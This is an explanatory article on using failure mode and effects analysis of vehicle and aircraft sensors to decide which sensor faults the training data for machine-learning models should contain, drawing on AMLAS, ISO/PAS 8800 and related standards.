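# Using failure mode and effects analysis to decide which sensor failures training data must contain

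## What an FMEA records and how a failed sensor affects a trained model

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how each part of a product or process can fail, why, and with what effects. A team of engineers works through the parts from the bottom up and records the answers in a table, preferably early in a project, when changes are still cheap. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to 1949 and a United States military standard, and credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s. SAE International, the engineering society that publishes one of the main FMEA standards, dates automotive use to the late 1960s.

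In cars and robots, sensor readings increasingly go to a trained model, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to many recorded examples. If all the examples come from healthy sensors, nobody knows what the model will do with the output of a broken one. An FMEA of the sensors already lists the ways they can break, so some safety engineers want to use that list to decide what the examples contain. Others would rather keep faulty data away from the model, or doubt that the list is complete enough to define a dataset.

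### The steps and the worksheet

In June 2019 two trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the VDA in Germany, merged their manuals into one handbook, which AIAG (2019) presented as the first international guide to the method. Until then a supplier with customers in both countries often had to prepare a separate FMEA for each. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023), a short guide from the VDA's quality centre, outlines the seven steps the handbook prescribes.

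The team first sets the boundaries of the analysis and chooses a baseline FMEA, which carries over lessons from earlier products. It then breaks the product down into systems, assemblies and components (structure analysis) and writes down what each must do (function analysis). In the failure analysis, the team links possible failures into chains. In the risk analysis, it records the measures already in place and rates each chain. During optimization, it decides on further measures, assigns each one a responsible person and a deadline, and later confirms that it worked. The process ends with a written report.

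Each chain links a failure cause, a failure mode and a failure effect. Quality Digest (2020), a trade journal, describes the mode as the way an element fails to do its job, the cause as the reason it fails, and the effect as what then happens, or fails to happen, at a higher level. The handbook places the mode at the element under study, the effect one level above it and the cause one level below. Barsalou points out that the labels therefore depend on the level of the analysis. For a camera supplier, a cracked seal is the cause, condensation on the lens is the mode and a blurred image is the effect. A car maker may enter the blurred image as a cause and a missed pedestrian as the effect.

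A trained model receives only the data that the sensor delivers, so the effects that matter here are those on the sensor's output. A failure mode's output effect is the change it makes to that data. Several failure modes can have the same output effect. For example, condensation, a scratched lens and an out-of-focus lens all blur the picture. An ordinary FMEA worksheet has no column for output effects. Its columns cover the item, its function, the chain of failures, the current prevention and detection measures, the ratings, the planned action with its owner and due date, and the new ratings once the action is complete.

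### From risk priority numbers to action priorities

Three ratings, each from 1 to 10, sum up a row. Severity (S) concerns the effect: a 10 can mean that a person may come to harm without warning, a 1 that nobody notices. Occurrence (O) expresses how often the cause arises despite the preventive measures. Detection (D) runs against intuition, because a low rating is good: at 1 the checks will very probably catch the cause or the mode, and at 10 they will probably miss it. For decades teams multiplied the three into a risk priority number,

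RPN = S × O × D,

which lies between 1 and 1,000, and worked down from the highest value until time or money ran out.

The multiplication is hard to defend because the ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without fixing the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Quality Digest gives an example of two failures that both score 240. One has S = 10, O = 8 and D = 3, and the few cases that go undetected can kill a customer. The other has S = 3, O = 8 and D = 10, and it constantly reaches customers but only mildly annoys them.

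SAE International played down RPN thresholds in the 2009 edition of its standard J1739. The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with an action priority. The team looks up the three ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and reads off a priority of high, medium or low. A high priority calls for an improvement or a written justification for not making one. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) adopted this method in J1739, though Barsalou notes that teams using the standard may still choose the RPN. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) has since "stabilized" J1739, a status for mature documents that SAE does not expect to change. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) is a separate general standard that covers products, processes and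 software.

To see how far the two rankings differ, Barsalou generated 10,000 combinations of ratings by computer. With an RPN threshold of 100, 5,141 of them required action, while 3,199 had a high action priority. Including medium priorities raised the second count to slightly over 5,250, which was not significantly different from the RPN count. The disagreement over individual combinations is more revealing, because 249 with a high action priority had an RPN below 100 and the threshold would have missed them. The ratings were shuffled numbers, with every rating equally common, and those in a real FMEA will cluster differently.

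Barsalou stresses that action priorities order the actions to take and do not measure the level of risk, which matters when a team uses them to rank data needs. An occurrence rating of 1 gives a low priority even when severity and detection are both rated 10, because in the handbook's table for processes a 1 means that the cause cannot physically produce the failure. A team that gives a 1 to a failure that is possible but very rare will therefore put it at the bottom of the list.

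### A row for a pressure sensor

The following row, with invented ratings, concerns a sensor that measures fluid pressure in a brake line.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Pressure sensor; measures brake-fluid pressure |
| Failure cause | Debris blocks the sensor's inlet |
| Failure mode | Reading stays at the pressure trapped behind the blockage |
| Failure effect | Controller brakes too weakly or too strongly |
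| Prevention in place | Filter in front of the inlet |
| Detection in place | At start-up, comparison with zero while the pedal is free |
| Ratings | S = 8, O = 4, D = 6 |
| RPN and action priority | 192; medium |
| Further action | Continuous comparison with the pedal position |
| Ratings afterwards | S = 8, O = 4, D = 3 |
| RPN and action priority afterwards | 96; medium |

The new check halves the RPN, but the action priority stays at medium on the matrix that Barsalou prints, because detection has little effect on the priority. A finer filter that also reduced occurrence to 2 would bring the priority down to low. Severity stays at 8 because neither measure makes wrong braking less dangerous when it happens.

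Real FMEA tables are often coarser than this. Bényei, Vida and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Highway-pilot Function Based on FMEA Safety Analysis*, analysed a motorway driving system, mainly to find out which failures a cyberattack could cause. Their radar has three failure modes: it detects an object that is not there, it misses one that is, or its electronics fail. A missed object that causes a false lane model has the highest RPN in the table, 9 × 5 × 4 = 180. False classification by the camera has a severity of only 6, although the table lists collision as an effect of both failures. Bényei and colleagues see the camera mainly as a support for the radar. They also treat a wrong signal and a missing signal from the speed sensor as one failure mode, which suits their purpose, but a dataset needs different examples for the two. An analysis of the camera as a device, like the one that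 researchers later used to alter training images, covers parts such as the lens and the image sensor.

### Working down from harm

Safety engineers also work in the opposite direction, starting with the whole vehicle. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which the team can do without knowing which sensors the car has. The team imagines a malfunction, such as brakes that deliver less force than the driver asks for, and places it in a driving situation, such as a wet motorway. It then rates how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. These three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The team also writes a safety goal, in this case that the car must not lose braking force unnoticed.

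The two analyses should agree. A team can work down from the braking hazard to the blocked inlet using a fault tree, a diagram of the single failures and combinations of failures that could cause the hazard. The FMEA starts at the blocked inlet and should lead to the same hazard. If an effect in the FMEA matches no hazard, or a known hazard has no FMEA row leading to it, one of the two analyses is incomplete.

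The 2019 handbook makes part of this link within the FMEA itself, in a supplement on monitoring and system response. The supplement covers failures during driving and how the vehicle reacts to them, and the version in J1739 has its own rating criteria for frequency and monitoring. Sphera, which sells FMEA software, describes the supplement as a way to identify failures that would defeat a vehicle's safety goals. For a trained model, the link explains why a given row matters, since the same blurred image is more serious for a model that triggers emergency braking than for one that counts free parking spaces.

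### Generic failures of a numerical sensor

Sensors that deliver a single number fail in fairly few recognisable ways, whatever the physical cause. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* defines failure modes by the values that appear at the sensor's interface, so they are output effects in the sense used here. In the table below, x(k) is the correct reading at time step k and y(k) is the reading that the sensor delivers. The causes are examples for a pressure sensor.

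| Failure | Delivered reading | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No output | y(k) is missing | Broken wire |
| Stuck value | y(k) = c | Blocked inlet |
| Offset | y(k) = x(k) + a | Bad calibration |
| Drift | y(k) = x(k) + r·(k − k₀), from step k₀ on | Ageing of the sensing element |
| Spikes | y(k) = x(k) + A at scattered steps, otherwise x(k) | Loose connector |
| Added noise | y(k) = x(k) + e(k), with e(k) random around zero | Electrical interference |
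| Delay | y(k) = x(k − d) | Overloaded data line |

Drift can be nonlinear. Among other sensor failures, *Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks through the Random Forest Classifier* includes a gain fault, which multiplies the reading by a constant. The survey includes a trimming failure, in which readings are correct inside an interval and altered outside it.

Such a list leaves out when a failure begins, how long it lasts and how much it varies. *Generic Sensor Failure Modeling for Cooperative Systems* (2018), from research groups in Magdeburg and Lisbon, offers a model that includes all three. The earlier work it reviews describes many failure types but gives few usable definitions. One earlier model distinguished 14 types but defined them only in words, and only three of the reviewed models were mathematically precise enough for two engineers to interpret them the same way. Verbal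 definitions are not enough to reproduce a failure in data, because a word like "drift" does not specify the numbers needed.

The 2018 model begins with the failure amplitude, the difference between the delivered and the correct reading, f(k) = y(k) − x(k), and splits it into a sum over N failure types:

f(k) = s₁(k)·f₁(k) + … + s_N(k)·f_N(k).

Each switch s is 1 while its failure type is active and 0 otherwise. Each fₙ is a fixed pattern multiplied by a random scale. The pattern gives the shape, for instance a spike, with its height normalised to between −1 and 1 and its duration to between 0 and 1. The scale is

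mₙ = σₙ·Qₙ(u) + μₙ,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, Qₙ converts it into a draw from whatever distribution fits the sensor, and the spread σₙ and the mean μₙ may change with time and with the measured value. Two further random quantities set the switch: the time until the next occurrence and the length of that occurrence. In the paper's example a spike begins at step 18, lasts 17 steps and has a scale of 3.0; after a pause of 16 steps it returns for 24 steps at half the height.

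Even for simple failures, the amplitude must depend on the measured value. A sensor stuck at c has the amplitude c − x(k), which is zero while the true pressure stays at c and grows as the pressure moves away. A delay of d steps has the amplitude x(k − d) − x(k), which is also zero while the pressure is constant. Recordings from a parked car could therefore contain both failures without showing either.

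The researchers also describe a way to extract the model automatically from recorded data. They tested it on a Sharp GP2D12, an infrared distance sensor, and report that it captured the sensor's failures appropriately when compared with traditional techniques. This sensor is a simple device that outputs one number at a time, whereas an image has millions of values that a single fault can disturb together. The equation also needs a substitute value when a reading is missing, because there is nothing to subtract x(k) from.

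### Failed sensor, bad conditions or weak model

A trained model can produce wrong output without a sensor failure. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the cause may be a camera failure, such as moisture entering through a cracked seal and clouding the image. But the camera may also be working properly in thick fog, or the image may be sharp and the model may never have learned to recognise a person pushing a bicycle.

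The clouded camera is a fault, and ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronic systems in vehicles. That standard calls for measures such as built-in checks, and for estimates of how much they catch (diagnostic coverage). Fog is environmental degradation, which means the surroundings spoil the data while the sensor works as designed. It falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality, or hazards that arise although nothing has broken. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare, spray or snow, that expose the limits of a design within its operating domain (the places, light, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to work). The model's failure to detect the cyclist on foot also falls under ISO 21448, as an insufficiency of the function, and calls for better training data or a better model rather than a better camera.

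The distinction determines who has to act, but it can be hard to see in the data. Haze from a wet lens and haze from fog may produce nearly the same pixels. Recordings of fog might therefore help a model cope with condensation, but only partly, because fog thickens with distance while droplets stay in place on the lens as the car moves. Mud on the lens is hard to assign to either standard, because the weather put it there and a cleaning system may have failed to remove it. An FMEA is designed to cover sensor faults, but it has rows for fog and glare only if the team included them in the scope of the analysis.

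### Why ordinary datasets contain few failures

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as how long to train. They keep the test set out of all these decisions and use the model's score on it to estimate how the model will perform in use. The estimate holds only for data like the data in the test set.

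Sensor failures hardly appear in any of the three. They are rare, especially on companies' recording vehicles, whose crews clean and maintain the sensors. Faulty recordings are usually discarded before labelling, because labels cost money and an annotator cannot draw a box around a car that is invisible in the image. Cleaning scripts also delete missing or impossible values automatically. The test score does not reveal the gap. If one frame in 10,000 shows a failure, a model that gets all those frames wrong and all others right still has an accuracy of 99.99 percent.

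A model's response to a failed sensor depends on how far the faulty reading lies from the training examples. Suppose the training pressures average 50 bar with a standard deviation of 10 bar, and the software replaces a missing reading with zero. The model then receives a value five standard deviations below the mean, where the examples did not constrain its output. If the sensor instead sticks at 50 bar, each value looks normal, and only earlier readings or a different sensor could reveal the fault. Conventional software might raise an error when a value is missing, but a neural network performs the same arithmetic on any number and returns an answer in the usual form.

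Adding a second sensor does not by itself protect a model from a sensor failure. For example, a simple model might estimate the pressure in a brake line from two sensors as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In recordings from healthy sensors, the two readings agree apart from noise, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits equally well, whether the weight is all on sensor 1, all on sensor 2 or split evenly. These models also perform equally well on a test set from healthy sensors. If sensor 1 develops an offset of 10 bar, the resulting error is w₁ × 10 bar, which is 10, 0 or 5 bar for these three weightings. Training examples in which sensor 1 is wrong would shift the weight towards sensor 2.

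## The view that failure analysis should dictate the training data

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers write down what the program must do, in increasing detail, before anyone writes code. A trained model has no written specification at the most detailed level, because its developers give it examples instead of instructions. Some safety engineers conclude that the examples are the specification. On this view, if the FMEA of a camera lists condensation on the lens and no training image shows it, the developers have left out a requirement.

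### Training data in place of a written specification

Banks and Ashmore (2019), of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, make this argument in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*. In conventional projects, developers break high-level requirements, which specify what the software must do, into low-level requirements, which specify how it must do it. The low-level requirements often contain formulas or an outline of the code, leaving programmers little to interpret. DO-178C, a key safety document for aircraft software, lists the checks that low-level requirements must pass, such as accuracy, consistency and traceability.

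Engineers cannot write low-level requirements for a trained model. If they could state exactly how it should behave in every case, they arguably should not use machine learning for a safety-related task. Its training data, learning algorithm and structure determine its behaviour instead. Banks and Ashmore therefore treat the data as an abstract form of low-level requirements and want it to pass equivalent checks. They use the DO-178C list of checks to derive nine areas in which developers need confidence in their data, including whether it covers abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

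Banks and Ashmore use the example of an unmanned aircraft that must recognise when it has landed on an unprepared strip. A neural network classifies the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed from its vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, airspeed and height measured by a laser altimeter. Banks and Ashmore want the training data to include sensors that give no reading, an impossible reading or a believable but wrong one. In one case, the altimeter shows 100 feet while the other three inputs indicate a landing. By labelling this example as a landing, the team decides that the network should rely on the three inputs that agree rather than the one that does not. In ordinary software, the same decision would be a line in a requirements document, where a reviewer could find it and object.

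The argument allows some conceivable failures to be left out, but Banks and Ashmore expect the team to decide consciously how much the system can cope with. They consider it reasonable to plan for one of four inputs failing, but unreasonable to plan for three failing at once. They do not discuss two failing at once, which could happen with any of six pairs.

Faulty readings can also make the training data inconsistent. After a very smooth landing in the wet, reflections may give the altimeter a falsely high reading while the accelerometers register almost nothing. The four inputs then look like flight, but the correct label is landing. More examples cannot help a network separate two situations that produce the same inputs. Banks and Ashmore suggest that the team may have to redesign the system, for instance by adding a sensor. Including the failure in the data would then have exposed a weakness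 in the choice of sensors, which is a reason to include it early.

Few people will deliberately land an aircraft with broken instruments, so most failure examples have to be synthetic. Banks and Ashmore warn that a tool that generates these examples can amplify any bias in the few real recordings it starts from. They accept that if there is no data on some conditions, the operator may have to restrict the aircraft's use until someone collects it.

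Banks and Ashmore's short position paper is about a fictional aircraft, and they trained no network. Their analogy is also weak in one respect, because a programmer has to implement a low-level requirement and a reviewer can check the code against it, whereas a network can train on a thousand landings with a failed altimeter and still get the next one wrong. Banks and Ashmore concede that current practice cannot fully assure the behaviour of a trained model through verification. They do establish the more modest point that a team that supplies no examples of a failure has given the model no information about how to handle it, and needs some other reason to believe that the system will be safe when the failure occurs.

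### How AMLAS gets from a hazard to a dataset

Researchers at the University of York have turned the idea into a procedure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages that run alongside a model's development. They produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version with a running example, a detector that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

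The first stage starts from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at speed. The team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It also estimates how many signs the car will pass and how many frames each will appear in. Braking performance determines how early the detector has to find the sign. These safety requirements do not depend on the technology, so a detector without machine learning would have to meet them too.

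In the second stage of AMLAS, the team translates the safety requirements into requirements on the model, which must cover at least performance and robustness. The example measures performance by mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. In the third stage, the team turns the model requirements into data requirements.

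| Level | Requirement in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Detector | Find the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres; report a sign that does not exist in under 1 percent of frames; place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Model, performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Model, robustness | The same score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |
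| Data | Samples for every viable combination of those levels |

The robustness requirement can cover sensor failures. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as good performance on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it, and they name sensor failure as one source of such differences, along with environmental ones like flooded roads. They suggest that the team list the dimensions on which inputs can vary, including those that follow from the technology's known failure modes. An FMEA of the camera is an obvious place to find these failure modes. If the team adds condensation as a dimension, with levels from none to heavy, a data requirement for images at each level follows, as it did for fog.

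The stop-sign example does not do this, because all six of its features describe the weather, the lighting or the environment, and none describes the condition of the camera. Later steps cannot restore a failure that the robustness requirement omits. The team checks whether the data is complete by comparing it with the list of features, so a dataset with no clouded images would pass.

A team can leave sensor failures out of its training data without violating AMLAS. The guidance uses "shall" for required elements and notes for clarifications. It requires robustness with a "shall", but mentions sensor failure and failure modes in notes. The team may also have good reasons to deal with a failure elsewhere. If conventional components provide redundancy, the model may have less to handle, and a requirement can state how reliable the sensor outputs are assumed to be. In both cases, AMLAS calls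 for the team to record its decision so that others can challenge it.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance for a failing camera

AMLAS data requirements must address four criteria. The York researchers explain them mostly with examples of healthy sensors, and each criterion raises a different difficulty when the sensor is degraded.

Relevance is how closely the data matches the system and its intended surroundings. The example requires images sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera. The developers recorded theirs with a different camera, which they justify by its comparable performance and identical resolution. That argument may be fair for new cameras but is weaker for old ones, because two models with the same resolution can have different seals, coatings and lens heaters, and so will cloud over differently. Under AMLAS, a team using simulated data should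 identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter for safety.

Completeness means the data covers all the listed dimensions of variation. The six features in the example have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for each type of sign, before the team removes impossible ones. Adding condensation as a seventh feature with three levels would raise the number to 5,184. Condensation is continuous, so the team has to divide it into levels and, according to Hawkins and colleagues, justify the division. If "heavy" covers everything from a slight haze around the sign to a uniformly grey image, a few mild examples will satisfy the requirement.

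Accuracy mainly concerns labels. In the example, the box around a stop sign must contain the entire sign even if something hides part of it. An annotator may not be able to see where the sign ends on a clouded image. If developers blurred a clean image by computer, they can keep the original label. If the image was already clouded when it was recorded, they need another source, such as a second camera that was working properly. If the sign is completely invisible, using a correct box trains the model to find something that is not in the pixels. The team then has to decide whether to keep the box, discard the image or introduce a label for unusable images.

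Routine data cleaning can remove faulty readings that were deliberately included. Hawkins and colleagues list removing noise and handling missing values among the usual preprocessing steps. AMLAS requires a log of the decisions made during collection, processing and augmentation, which could record which faults are deliberate and must be kept.

Balance refers to the distribution of the samples. The example calls for equal numbers of each type of road sign, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that a dataset balanced by class can still be unbalanced in another important respect. They cite a model for predicting kidney failure in which 93.6 percent of the training records came from men. A sign dataset in which every clouded image shows a speed limit would have a similar defect, since the model might learn to associate blur with speed limits. Paterson and colleagues accept that safety-relevant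 samples are often hard to obtain and ask for enough of them to meet the model's requirements, but they don't specify a number.

These criteria apply mainly to the data used for development. AMLAS also requires a verification set, which people independent of the developers assemble to try to break the model. They keep it secret because developers who saw it could fix the individual examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The set does not have to be balanced and should contain a surplus of difficult cases. One example that Hawkins and colleagues give for this stage resembles a row in a camera FMEA. Material on a lens blurs parts of the image, so testers can increase the blur until the model fails, then compare that level with the blur they expect in service. The example concerns testing, however, and if the training images were all sharp, the test may only confirm that the model cannot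 handle blur.

Hawkins and colleagues claim that the data must make it possible to develop a safe model. They acknowledge that even a dataset that satisfies all four criteria does not guarantee one.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of datasets

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle systems that contain AI. It is a publicly available specification, and compliance is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. According to its introduction, applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on every product. Developers have to construct a safety argument for their own system and supply their own hazard analysis, which is outside the document's scope.

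The data clause of ISO/PAS 8800 describes a life cycle in which developers write requirements for a dataset, design and implement it, verify it against the requirements, validate it for its intended use and maintain it. The longest part of the clause covers safety analysis of the dataset. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists the binding requirements. Developers must define the life cycle, look for insufficiencies in the dataset that could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement, and find their root causes. The dataset requirements must address these insufficiencies, include countermeasures and be traceable to the AI safety requirements.

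None of the requirements Hawkins lists mentions failed sensors. As in AMLAS, a sensor failure is included in the dataset if an AI safety requirement already covers it. According to ISO, the specification covers malfunctioning behaviour as well as insufficient performance. But its introduction says that it adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of the AI system and extends ISO 21448 to address insufficiencies, and that its safety analysis for AI systems concentrates on insufficiencies.

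Qualcomm engineers Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) try to make the dataset rules concrete in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. They list nine properties from the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Their description of completeness includes "plausible data perturbations", which is broad enough to cover the output of a failing sensor. They also recommend FMEA, but as one of several ways to find faults, such as wrong labels, in the dataset and the process that produces it.

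The three example requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues give do not concern failed sensors. One sets a minimum of 2,200 frames for the real-world test set. Another sets a minimum of 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. The third allows annotated pedestrians only if no more than 70 percent of the person is hidden. A tool can check all three automatically, so they illustrate verifiable requirements well. The researchers give no calculation to show why 2,200 frames or 10,000 images should be enough.

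Two of these requirements could even keep sensor failures out of the training data. Requiring full annotation excludes images too clouded to label. If annotators count mud on the lens as occlusion, a pedestrian who is 80 percent covered by it falls outside the limit. Developers who want such images would need to write an exception.

Public datasets are unlikely to fill the gap. Abbaspour and colleagues checked KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three widely used collections of real driving data, for documented evidence of the nine properties. They found only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness, because the publications did not set explicit targets for what the data should cover. They relied on the published descriptions and did not inspect the recordings.

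### The gap between the hardware team and the data team

Hawkins, who is also the first author of the AMLAS guidance, wrote his worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for BSI, the British standards body. It uses the same stop-sign detector and six features. He limits the example to errors that arise from functional insufficiencies of the learned component, and assumes that other work covers the risks from "random hardware failures or systematic faults in the execution platform". The execution platform is the computing hardware and software that runs the model. He does not mention cameras or other sensors in this assumption, although a reader could take "random hardware failures" to include them. He also lists the general rule that developers must follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults.

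A damaged camera does appear later in the example. A processing step ahead of the model might reject images that are too dark or noisy, or show dead pixels or other detectable damage, and the vehicle could then enter a safe state. This lets the model's developers assume a certain image quality. The step would presumably reject a heavily clouded image but might pass a slightly clouded one to the model, although no robustness or data requirement in the example mentions condensation.

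The hardware and data teams can each do their work properly and still leave undetected failures unaddressed. Suppose a fleet's cameras develop a dangerous failure once in a million operating hours, and the built-in checks have a diagnostic coverage of 90 percent. If 100,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year, 40 cameras will fail dangerously each year and the checks will miss 4 of them. The hardware team may consider that rate acceptable, perhaps because it expects the model to tolerate a little blur. The data team has assumed that the checks remove bad images. Nobody has asked how the model handles the 4 missed failures, which are the ones for which training and test examples would be most useful.

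Hawkins presents a simplified, single pass through the process and does not claim to cover every requirement, so his example is no evidence that manufacturers overlook sensor faults. But it shows how easily the boundary between two standards can also divide two teams. Data teams also have a practical reason not to take on more work unasked. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 per type on average, already fewer than the 1,728 combinations of its six features.

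The strongest practical argument for this view is that the hardware team knows which failures its checks will miss, and the data team can address those failures only if it receives a list of them. Not every failure on the list has to go into the training set, but once the list is shared, someone has to decide whether a check, a redundant sensor or the model itself will handle each one.

### What European law adds

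Unlike AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800, the European Union's AI Act is law, although its duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Article 10 calls for training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. If a system has to keep working with degraded sensors, a dataset that is complete for that purpose includes correctly labelled examples of sensor faults. This supports keeping faulty readings, although a data team could read "free of errors" as an instruction to delete them.

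Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, including sensor failures. But providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, so the article does not oblige them to train a model on failed sensor data.

Neither article applies directly to cars or aircraft. The Act leaves both to sectoral legislation, and the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new AI rules under that legislation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has issued guidance under which an applicant defines the operating domain of a learned component and shows that the data is complete and representative of that domain. As with the robustness features in AMLAS, whether the data must cover sensors in poor condition depends on whether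 the applicant includes them in the description of the domain.

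## How a row of the FMEA becomes a data requirement

A data team that receives a list of camera failures still has to work out what to record and how to label it. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) link failures to data requirements, using the example of a car that must stop when somebody is using a pedestrian crossing. The detector has to keep working despite defined component failures, so the data must include a sufficient range of examples that reflect the effects of the system's failure modes. They suggest an FMEA as a source of these failure modes.

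They then checked JAAD, a public collection of videos of pedestrians filmed from cars. It failed this requirement because it had no samples derived from identified failures. A dataset with three images taken through a wet lens would have been harder to judge, because the requirement sets no number for "sufficient range".

Published methods cover some of the steps for turning an FMEA row into a checkable data requirement. The procedure below combines these methods and adds the missing steps, but as a whole it is not an established method.

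| Step | What the team does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the rows whose failure reaches the model as altered data | Published method for cameras |
| 2 | Merge rows with the same output effect | Synthesis |
| 3 | Give each effect a measurable severity scale and range | Published in outline; the measurable scale is a synthesis |
| 4 | Cross the severity levels with conditions of the operating domain | Published method for cameras |
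| 5 | State the correct response at each severity | Synthesis |
| 6 | Fix the source, labels and quantity of the data | Synthesis of separate proposals |
| 7 | Write an acceptance test and a trace back to the row | Published in parts; the link to an FMEA row is a synthesis |

The same example runs through all seven steps, and its numbers are invented except where a source is named. It starts from a row for a car's front camera. A worn seal lets moisture in (the cause), condensation forms on the lens (the failure mode) and the car fails to stop for a pedestrian (the effect). Severity is 9, occurrence 4 and detection 6, which gives a risk priority number of 9 × 4 × 6 = 216.

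### Selecting and merging rows

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) describe the closest published method for the early steps. They build on an earlier list of 30 factors that disturb a car's camera, grouped into manufacturing variation, change over time, usage, environment and interaction with other systems. For each factor, they ask whether it alters pixel brightness or colour, pixel position, the frame rate or the number of dropped frames. They exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or the number of dropped frames, because the content of the remaining images is intact.

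For each FMEA row, a team can ask whether the failure alters the input the model receives. Condensation alters the pixels, so its row becomes a data requirement. A severed cable delivers no image to put in a dataset, so its row goes to the engineers who design the fallback, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor. For dropped frames, the answer depends on the model. They can be left out for a model that processes each image on its own, but a model that estimates speed from successive images receives altered input when one is missing.

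The remaining rows are worth comparing with published lists. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) includes dust, droplets and lens defects among the conditions that a vision system should withstand, but says it is difficult to show that such a list is complete. Shahbeigi and Proma's team lists 22 factors in a table that omits condensation; the closest are pollutant ingress and obstructions.

The next step is to merge rows that the same examples and the same correct response would cover. A worn seal, a failed lens heater and a saturated drying agent inside the housing can all lead to the same haze, and with three requirements the team would collect the same images three times. A scratch also blurs the picture, but it needs its own requirement because it stays in one place and doesn't evaporate. Sorting failures by pixel brightness and position is too coarse, because haze and dead pixels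 both change brightness.

The merged entry lists the numbers of all its rows and takes the highest of their severity ratings. Their occurrence ratings cannot simply be added. If two independent causes are each rated 4 because they produce haze once in 10,000 operating hours, haze occurs about once in 5,000 hours, which does not correspond to a rating of 8.

### Severity levels and operating conditions

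Shahbeigi and Proma's team give each factor a few discrete states. A lens scratch, for instance, is normal if it is visually insignificant, low if the model can tolerate it and high if it impairs object detection. These definitions are convenient but partly circular as a data requirement, because a scratch could move from high to low if developers improve the model, even though the image has not changed. A dataset needs a scale that people can apply without running the model.

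For condensation, the team could photograph a chart of black and white stripes through the dry lens and again through the wet one. The contrast of the stripes is

C = (I_max − I_min) / (I_max + I_min),

where I_max and I_min are the brightness values of the white and black stripes. The severity measure is the share of contrast that remains, C_wet / C_dry. If the stripes measure 200 and 20 through the dry lens, the contrast is 180/220, or 0.82. If they measure 140 and 80 through the wet lens, it is 60/220, or 0.27, so about 33 percent of the contrast remains. The example divides the scale into four levels, from light haze (75 to under 95 percent) to an almost opaque lens (under 25 percent).

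The range should extend as far as the failure plausibly goes in service. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies this principle to a detector that failed in fog, treating 50 percent fog as relevant to the requirements because it is plausible in use, unlike extreme and unrealistic conditions. The example includes an opaque lens, though it is extreme, because a car parked outdoors on a cold night may well have one in the morning.

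How hard an image is depends on the pedestrian's distance and the lighting as well as the severity of the haze. On JAAD, the detector that Gauerhof and colleagues trained had a log-average miss rate (a summary of the share of pedestrians it missed at different rates of false alarms) of 46.78 percent for unobstructed pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall and 7.96 percent for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. Distant pedestrians are already difficult without haze, so a mild haze that does little harm at 15 metres may hide someone at 60. Lighting matters because droplets scatter light from oncoming headlights at night.

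The example therefore crosses the four severity levels with three light levels and three distance bands, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells. Each cell is one combination, such as level 2 haze at dusk with a pedestrian 25 to 50 metres away.

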